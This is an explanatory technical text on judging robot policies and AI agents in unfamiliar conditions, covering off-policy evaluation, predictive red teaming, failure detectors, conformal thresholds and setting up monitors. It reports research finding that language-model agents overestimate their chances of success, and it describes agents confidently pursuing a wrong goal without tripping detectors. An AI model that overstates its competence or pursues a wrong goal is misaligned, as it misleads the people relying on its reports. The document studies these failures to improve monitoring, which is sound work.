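Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from recordings of another. It needs more than photographs, because the recordings must include actions and rewards from the new setting. The company might have recordings of an older robot working on houseboats under supervision. The basic method gives each recording a weight, which is the product over all its steps of

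probability that the new policy takes the recorded action / probability that the old policy took it.

The estimate is the average of each recording's total reward multiplied by its weight. The weights can vary enormously. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two grasps at each of ten steps, and the new one always uses the first grasp. A recording gets a weight of 1,024 if it uses the first grasp at every step, and zero otherwise. With 1,000 recordings, there is a 38% chance that every weight is zero, and the estimate is then zero however good the new policy is.

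Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, note that the variance of this method can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In their experiments it worked well only when the two policies were similar. They propose running the new policy in a simulator and correcting for the difference between the simulator and reality. Each simulated step gets the weight

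probability of the next state in reality / probability of the next state in the simulator,

given the same current state and action. If a plate slips in 10% of simulated grasps but 20% of real ones, a simulated slip gets a weight of 2 and a successful grasp a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The simulated success rate of 90% then becomes 0.9 × 0.89, or 80%, which is correct.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so Katdare and colleagues train neural networks to estimate the ratio from simulated and real recordings. The real recordings can come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Halving the guaranteed limit on the ratio's error takes 16 times as much data. The limit on the error in the final performance estimate grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they kept episodes to about 100 steps. The correction can't account for events that never happen in the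 simulator, such as a boat rocking in the wash of a passing ship.

In a test with a real robot arm moving to five goal positions, the average score was −0.911. The simulator alone predicted −1.181, an error of about 30%, and the corrected estimate was −1.095, an error of about 20%. The arm used a simple controller instead of a learned policy. For the real arm, Katdare and colleagues compared only average scores and didn't measure correlation across policies, so the test doesn't show whether the method can rank real policies correctly.

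### Predicting failures from edited images

A company may not have any images from the new conditions, but it can make some by editing old ones. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, use this to predict which changes will make a robot fail. Their method, RoboART, has five steps:

1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary episodes, and use an image generator to change one condition, for example by adding a person near the table.
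2. Generate four versions of each edit, and have a vision-language model choose the best one or reject them all.
3. Feed each edited image to the policy, and measure how far the network's internal representation of it is from those of the most similar training images.
4. Choose a threshold so that the share of ordinary images beyond it equals the robot's ordinary failure rate.
5. Predict that the robot's success rate in the changed condition will equal the share of edited images within the threshold.

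This method resembles thresholded confidence, but it uses distance from the training images instead of confidence. If a robot succeeds 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, the threshold is set to flag 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 90% of images taken with a higher table, the predicted success rate for that table is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two policies in more than 500 real trials, covering 12 changes to the lighting, the background, nearby objects and people, and the table height. The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points. Some of that error probably came from the real trials, because a success rate measured in 20 attempts can have a standard error of up to 11 points.

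The rankings were good enough to guide data collection. The experimenters recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where one policy was predicted to do worst (blue light, a blue background and a different table height). After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often under other colours of light and background, for which there were no new demonstrations.

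RoboART can't detect changes that don't appear in the image, such as a heavier plate that looks the same. It also uses only the first image of each episode, so it may miss problems that arise later. The edits can be unrealistic, with shadows that don't match the new lighting or objects that are inconsistent between camera views.

A spurious feature could cause a less obvious failure. If a robot has learned to carry plates left and its network ignores the sink, moving the sink in the image will barely change the network's representation. RoboART would then wrongly predict success. A developer who suspects this can repeat the moved-sink test on the edited images by checking whether the policy's actions change when the sink moves.

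### Choosing a method

For the dishwasher classifier, labelling a few inputs may be better than any of these methods. If someone labels 100 plates chosen at random from the houseboats, the measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, however the houseboats differ from the training homes. For a whole policy, estimates from these methods are more useful for deciding which conditions to try first, under supervision, than for deciding that trials are unnecessary.

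| Method | What it needs | How it can fail without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old results | Labelled old examples similar to the new inputs | The right answers for those inputs have changed |
| Average confidence | Calibrated confidence in the new setting | The classifier is confident and wrong |
| Thresholded confidence | Labelled old examples and unlabelled new inputs | Errors no longer match the number of low-confidence inputs |
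| Disagreement between two runs | Two training runs | Both models make the same mistake |
| Agreement line | At least three neural networks and labelled old examples | Agreement follows a line that accuracy does not |
| Limit from a critic | Access to the classifier's features or outputs | The features leave out the difference that matters |
| Off-policy evaluation | Recorded actions and rewards from the new setting | Few or no recordings match what the new policy would do |
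| Simulator with reweighted steps | A simulator and recordings from the new setting | Some real events never happen in the simulator |
| Predictive red teaming | Ordinary images, an image editor and access to the policy's network | The change is invisible, or the policy ignores it |

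## How a running system can judge its own competence

A robot has to decide during each attempt whether to carry on, stop or ask for help. Detectors that predict its failures do fairly well on familiar tasks and much worse on new ones. *SAFE* (2025) reports real-robot tests in which a failed attempt got a higher failure score than a successful one about 87% of the time on familiar tasks but only 64% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

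### Three separate judgements

The robot may need to judge whether its input is unusual, whether it is likely to fail, and whether it is pursuing the right goal. A monitor can get any one of these right and the other two wrong. In the table, "fail" means dropping or damaging a plate.

| What happens | Is the input unusual? | Will the robot fail? | Is its goal right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plates are an unfamiliar orange. The robot carries them safely to the left, but the sink is on the right | "Yes" (correct) | "Yes" (wrong) | "Yes" (wrong) |
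| The plates look familiar but are much heavier. The robot drops one on its way to the left, and the sink is again on the right | "No" (wrong) | "Yes" (correct) | "Yes" (wrong) |
| The plates are paper, but the network represents them like china. The robot heads for the sink and crushes one | "No" (wrong) | "No" (wrong) | "Yes" (correct) |

Many detectors treat anything unusual as a likely failure. *SAFE* argues that this is too strict for a general-purpose robot, which often meets new tasks that it can do. *VLAConf* (2026) likewise separates how closely the robot's state resembles successful demonstrations from how likely the robot is to succeed.

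### Distance from familiar data

A policy's network turns each camera image and instruction into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. A novelty detector measures how far this list is from those in stored runs. If the developer has both successful and failed runs, a simple failure score is

average distance to the nearest successful examples − average distance to the nearest failed examples.

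If these distances are 5 and 2, the score is 3. A higher score means that the situation looks more like past failures.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much each number normally varies. Suppose the representation had only two numbers, brightness and grip width. Brightness averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and grip width averages 8 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. An input with a brightness of 60 and a grip width of 10 cm is one standard deviation from the average in brightness and four in grip width. If the two vary independently, its distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, and nearly all of that comes from grip width.

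Failed runs are hard to collect, and the next failure may be of a new kind. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful runs. Its best method for scoring observations trains a network to map familiar ones to a standard normal distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to map to a vector unusually far from zero, so the score is the vector's squared length.

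FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks and on real robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills. With the best method for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the best method was picked after seeing the results.

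Speed matters too. An earlier method, STAC, samples 256 possible plans at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous plans. This took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the noise-based score. In nearly all the simulated cases, STAC raised the alarm only after a successful run would normally have finished.

### Disagreement among networks

Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same job. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, calculate it for continuous actions as

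disagreement = average over the parts of the action of the standard deviation of the networks' outputs.

If four networks would move the gripper 9, 10, 10 and 11 cm, the standard deviation is 0.7 cm. If they would move it 2, 10, 10 and 18 cm, it is 5.7 cm, which suggests that the training data did not determine how far to move it here.

The probability that a single policy gives to its chosen action is a poorer signal of competence. A robot that can walk round either side of a table may give each route a probability of 50% and succeed with both. Some training methods also reward a policy for keeping its actions varied, which lowers these probabilities even if the policy is competent.

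An ensemble can also consist of critics, which estimate how much reward is still to come. If four critics predict 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, their standard deviation is 0.07. If they predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, it is 0.32.

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use the variance among critics to decide whether a policy is ready to leave the simulator:

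1. Train the critics to be accurate on ordinary simulated runs, but push their predictions away from their usual targets on runs from a slightly randomised simulator, so that they disagree about unfamiliar conditions.
2. Apply the critics to a small set of recordings from the place where the robot will work, and calculate their variance.
3. If the variance is above a chosen threshold, add the randomised runs to the ordinary ones, randomise the simulator more widely and train again.
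4. Deploy the policy once the variance falls below the threshold.

Someone has to supply recordings from the new place, but the robot doesn't have to practise there. If the variance never falls far enough, either the simulator varies the wrong things or the recordings are unsuitable. Low variance doesn't prove that the policy works, because all the critics may have learned the same mistake.

### Detectors that learn from failures

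*SAFE* trains a small network on the policy's internal representations from successful and failed runs. Training requires only a label for whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. The real-robot test used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. It averaged results over five splits, each with three tasks held out.

On the robot, the best version scored 87% on familiar tasks and 64% on unseen ones, the highest of any method tested. A nearest-neighbour distance scored 80% and 60%. In simulation, the best version's average score fell much less, from 81% on familiar tasks to 78% on unseen ones. The experimenters suggest that the larger drop on the robot occurred because the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common.

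These scores don't show whether an alarm comes in time to prevent the failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted an alarm only if it came by the moment the mistake became apparent. They trained their own detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before that moment, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure instead of its aftermath. An AI model labelled these moments from video, so some of the labels may be wrong.

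The table gives their results for simulated tasks that required a skill absent from the detector's training. The score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score about 20 at best.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | Tasks with a new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| *SAFE* | 62.5 | 30.1 |
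| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 |

Distance was the best of the three detectors on familiar tasks but useless on new skills, probably because every new skill looks unusual whether or not the robot can do it. A developer who tested the detectors only on familiar tasks would have picked the wrong one. *FailureSpot* (2026) splits its tasks more strictly than most, training its detector on three and testing it on seven others. On the real robot, VLA-TuG's score fell from 47.6 to 25.8, barely above *SAFE*'s 25.1.

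A detector can also help explain a failure. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, break the policy's internal activity into features and name those that reliably match a concept. If the feature for "gripper about to close" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot is closing its gripper too early. With all three policies they tested in simulation, the named features detected failures about as well as the full internal activity, and with π0.5 the named features also produced half as many false alarms.

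*VLA-FAIL* (2026), another detector, needs no failed runs and combines distance with the consistency of successive plans. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to warn earlier by predicting the outcome of a proposed action and estimating the risk before the robot takes it.

### Conformal prediction

A developer needs a threshold to turn a failure score into an alarm. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past cases so that a certain kind of error stays below a target rate.

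Suppose the company has 99 successful runs that it did not use to train the detector, and accepts false alarms in 10% of successful runs. It records the highest failure score in each run and sorts the 99 scores. The threshold is the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run sets off a false alarm only if that score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10%.

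The calculation controls only false alarms, so it works even with a score that predicts failure poorly. If failed runs scored no higher than successful ones, the same threshold would catch just 10% of failures. With fewer than nine scores, no threshold can guarantee a 10% false-alarm rate. *SAFE* and FAIL-Detect vary the threshold during the run, because a score that is normal near the end of a task may be a bad sign at the start.

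A robot can use the same idea to decide when to ask for help. In 2023, Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. To calibrate it, the developer takes situations where the right step is known and subtracts the model's probability for that step from 1. If the 90th smallest of 99 such values is 0.7, the robot keeps every proposed step with a probability of at least 0.3. It acts if only one step remains and otherwise asks a person.

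If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the model might give the plastic bowl a score of 0.50 and the metal one 0.42. Both stay in the set, so the robot asks which one. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays in the set and the robot goes ahead. The right step stays in the set at least 90% of the time in situations like those used for calibration, so the robot takes the right step at least that often if people answer correctly. Nothing limits how often the robot asks, so if its model rarely favoured one option strongly, it would still meet the target by asking nearly every time.

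### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, which may not hold for a robot in an unfamiliar kind of home.

Podolinsky and colleagues measured how much the assumption matters by calibrating VLA-TuG in three ways for a false-alarm rate of 20%. They repeated the test in 14 simulated runs, with these average results:

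| Calibration method | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Failures caught in time, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 19% | 37% | 62% |
| Threshold that changes during the run | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| Joint test of two targets | 10% | 16% | 37% |

The first two methods met the 20% target on unseen tasks in only three of the 14 runs. In tests of *SAFE*, false alarms on unseen tasks also exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

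The joint test looks for a threshold that keeps false alarms to 20% and catches at least 35% of failures in time. If the calibration data don't support both claims with 90% confidence, the test gives no threshold, which happened in seven of the 14 runs. In the other seven, the threshold always met both targets on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in five runs and the target for catching failures in four. The table makes this method look somewhat better than it is, because the averages leave out the runs where it gave no threshold. The method also avoids false alarms partly by raising fewer alarms of any kind. But when the test gives no threshold, the developer at least learns that the detector isn't good enough.

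Having both targets also makes it possible to work out what an alarm means. If a share π of attempts would fail, the detector catches a share β of them, and it raises false alarms in a share α of the others, then

probability that an alarm is right = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

In these simulations, about 58% of attempts failed. The detector caught 35% of failures (β = 0.35) and raised false alarms in 20% of successful attempts (α = 0.20), so about 71% of its alarms were correct. If a robot failed in only 5% of attempts, about 8% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, and the robot's owner might soon start ignoring them.

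Several methods make the assumption less strict. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. This assumes that real changes will resemble the ones the developer made. With these runs, a measure of how well the detector separates failures from successes rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on one real-robot policy and from 0.55 to 0.67 on another. Always predicting failure scores 0 on this measure, so its scale differs from that of *SAFE*'s own results. For the first policy, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, was still only 0.54. Raising an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed.

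A company can instead calibrate the detector's thresholds in the new setting. Xu and colleagues did this when they gave their robots a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, several detectors flagged most of the runs, including successful ones. Successful runs often scored higher than usual because they were slower and jerkier. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but the company has to supervise the robot there until it has enough successes.

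If the company has only unlabelled inputs from the new setting, it can give more weight to calibration runs that resemble them. Like reweighting old test results, this assumes covariate shift. The company can also adjust the threshold after each error. This can bring the average error rate back to its target over a long period, even if conditions change, but it needs prompt feedback and doesn't protect the first few customers.

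### Language models' estimates of their own ability

A language model can output an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether their answers would be correct. This ability partly generalised to new kinds of question, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

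Judging competence is harder for agents, because their success depends on many steps and on how the environment responds. Barkan, Black and Sourbut reported in 2025 that all the language models they tested overestimated their chances of success, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. After seeing examples of their own earlier failures, some models estimated their chances more realistically, but others did not.

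Suppose a booking agent estimates its chance of success at 90% for simple changes and 70% for refunds, but succeeds 60% and 40% of the time. It ranks the tasks correctly but overstates both chances by 30 points. The company running it can correct this by subtracting 30 points, as long as the agent keeps using the same booking system. In another company's system the error may be 10 points or 50, and it can only be measured with results from that system.

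Overconfidence leads to bad decisions even if the agent weighs the costs correctly. If asking a person costs £2 and a failed booking costs £40, the agent should go ahead only when its chance of failure is below 2/40, or 5%. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 97% will therefore go ahead. If the true chance is 80%, the failures cost an average of £8 per booking, four times as much as asking. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly sensible given their estimates of success, but that those estimates were too high.

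### Why a wrong goal raises no alarm

An agent that has learned the wrong goal may be very good at achieving it. The CoinRun agents that ignored the misplaced coin moved skilfully through levels that looked familiar, so a novelty detector would have had little to flag. The agents in an ensemble would all have run right, and their critics' estimates could also have varied little from one another, since those estimates hardly depended on the coin.

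Calibration doesn't help if it uses the same kinds of environment as training. If the sink is on the left in every training and calibration kitchen, a robot that has learned to go left succeeds, and the developer records its confident behaviour as correct. When the sink is on the right, the robot's uncertainty score may be as low as in a successful run. A language model can be just as confident that it will complete a task other than the one it was given.

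A detector can learn to recognise some wrong goals if its training data include examples labelled as failures. In one set of 1,258 simulated failures, Podolinsky and colleagues classed 37% as acting on the wrong object, more than any other type. The detector could learn from these because the experimenters knew which object was right. But it can't learn from a mistake that never appears in the data or that labellers always marked as a success.

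The more reliable check is to compare the result with what the user asked for, using information that doesn't come from the policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one detector for erratic actions and a separate vision-language model to check whether the robot is steadily doing something that doesn't solve the task. The second could flag a robot that smoothly carries plates away from the sink. Using both can increase false alarms, since two detectors that each flag 10% of successful runs could together flag up to 20%. For a booking agent, the check could simply be to look up whether the refund has reached the customer.

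### Setting up a monitor

1. **Calibrate on held-out environments, not just held-out episodes.** If the company trains its detector in 20 kitchens and calibrates it on other runs from the same kitchens, the threshold is valid only for those kitchens. A better method is to take one successful run from each of 99 homes that played no part in training the policy or the detector. The 90th smallest score then gives a 10% false-alarm rate for successful runs in new homes of the same kind.

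2. **Set the threshold from the costs of asking and failing.** Suppose the robot would fail in 10 of every 100 attempts, asking for help costs £2, and help always prevents the failure. With a failure cost of £30, the lower of these two thresholds is cheaper:

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Requests per 100 attempts | Total cost per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 10.5 | £141 |
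| Low | 80% | 20% | 26 | £112 |

If a failure cost only £10, the totals would be £61 and £72, and the high threshold would be cheaper.

3. **Log every alarm, refusal and request for help.** The log should include the score, the situation and what happened next. If the robot always stops at an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. Where it is safe, the company should let a random sample of flagged attempts continue with a person standing by, so that it can measure the false-alarm rate. It should also check a sample of attempts with no alarm, because a wrong goal will show up there.

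4. **Recheck after deployment.** The company should compare false alarms and missed failures in each new group of homes with the rates it expected. It should also recalibrate after every update to the policy, because the update can change the internal representations that the detector reads. The computing cost is small, since VLA-TuG trains in about seven seconds on one graphics card. Most of the expense is in collecting and labelling new runs.
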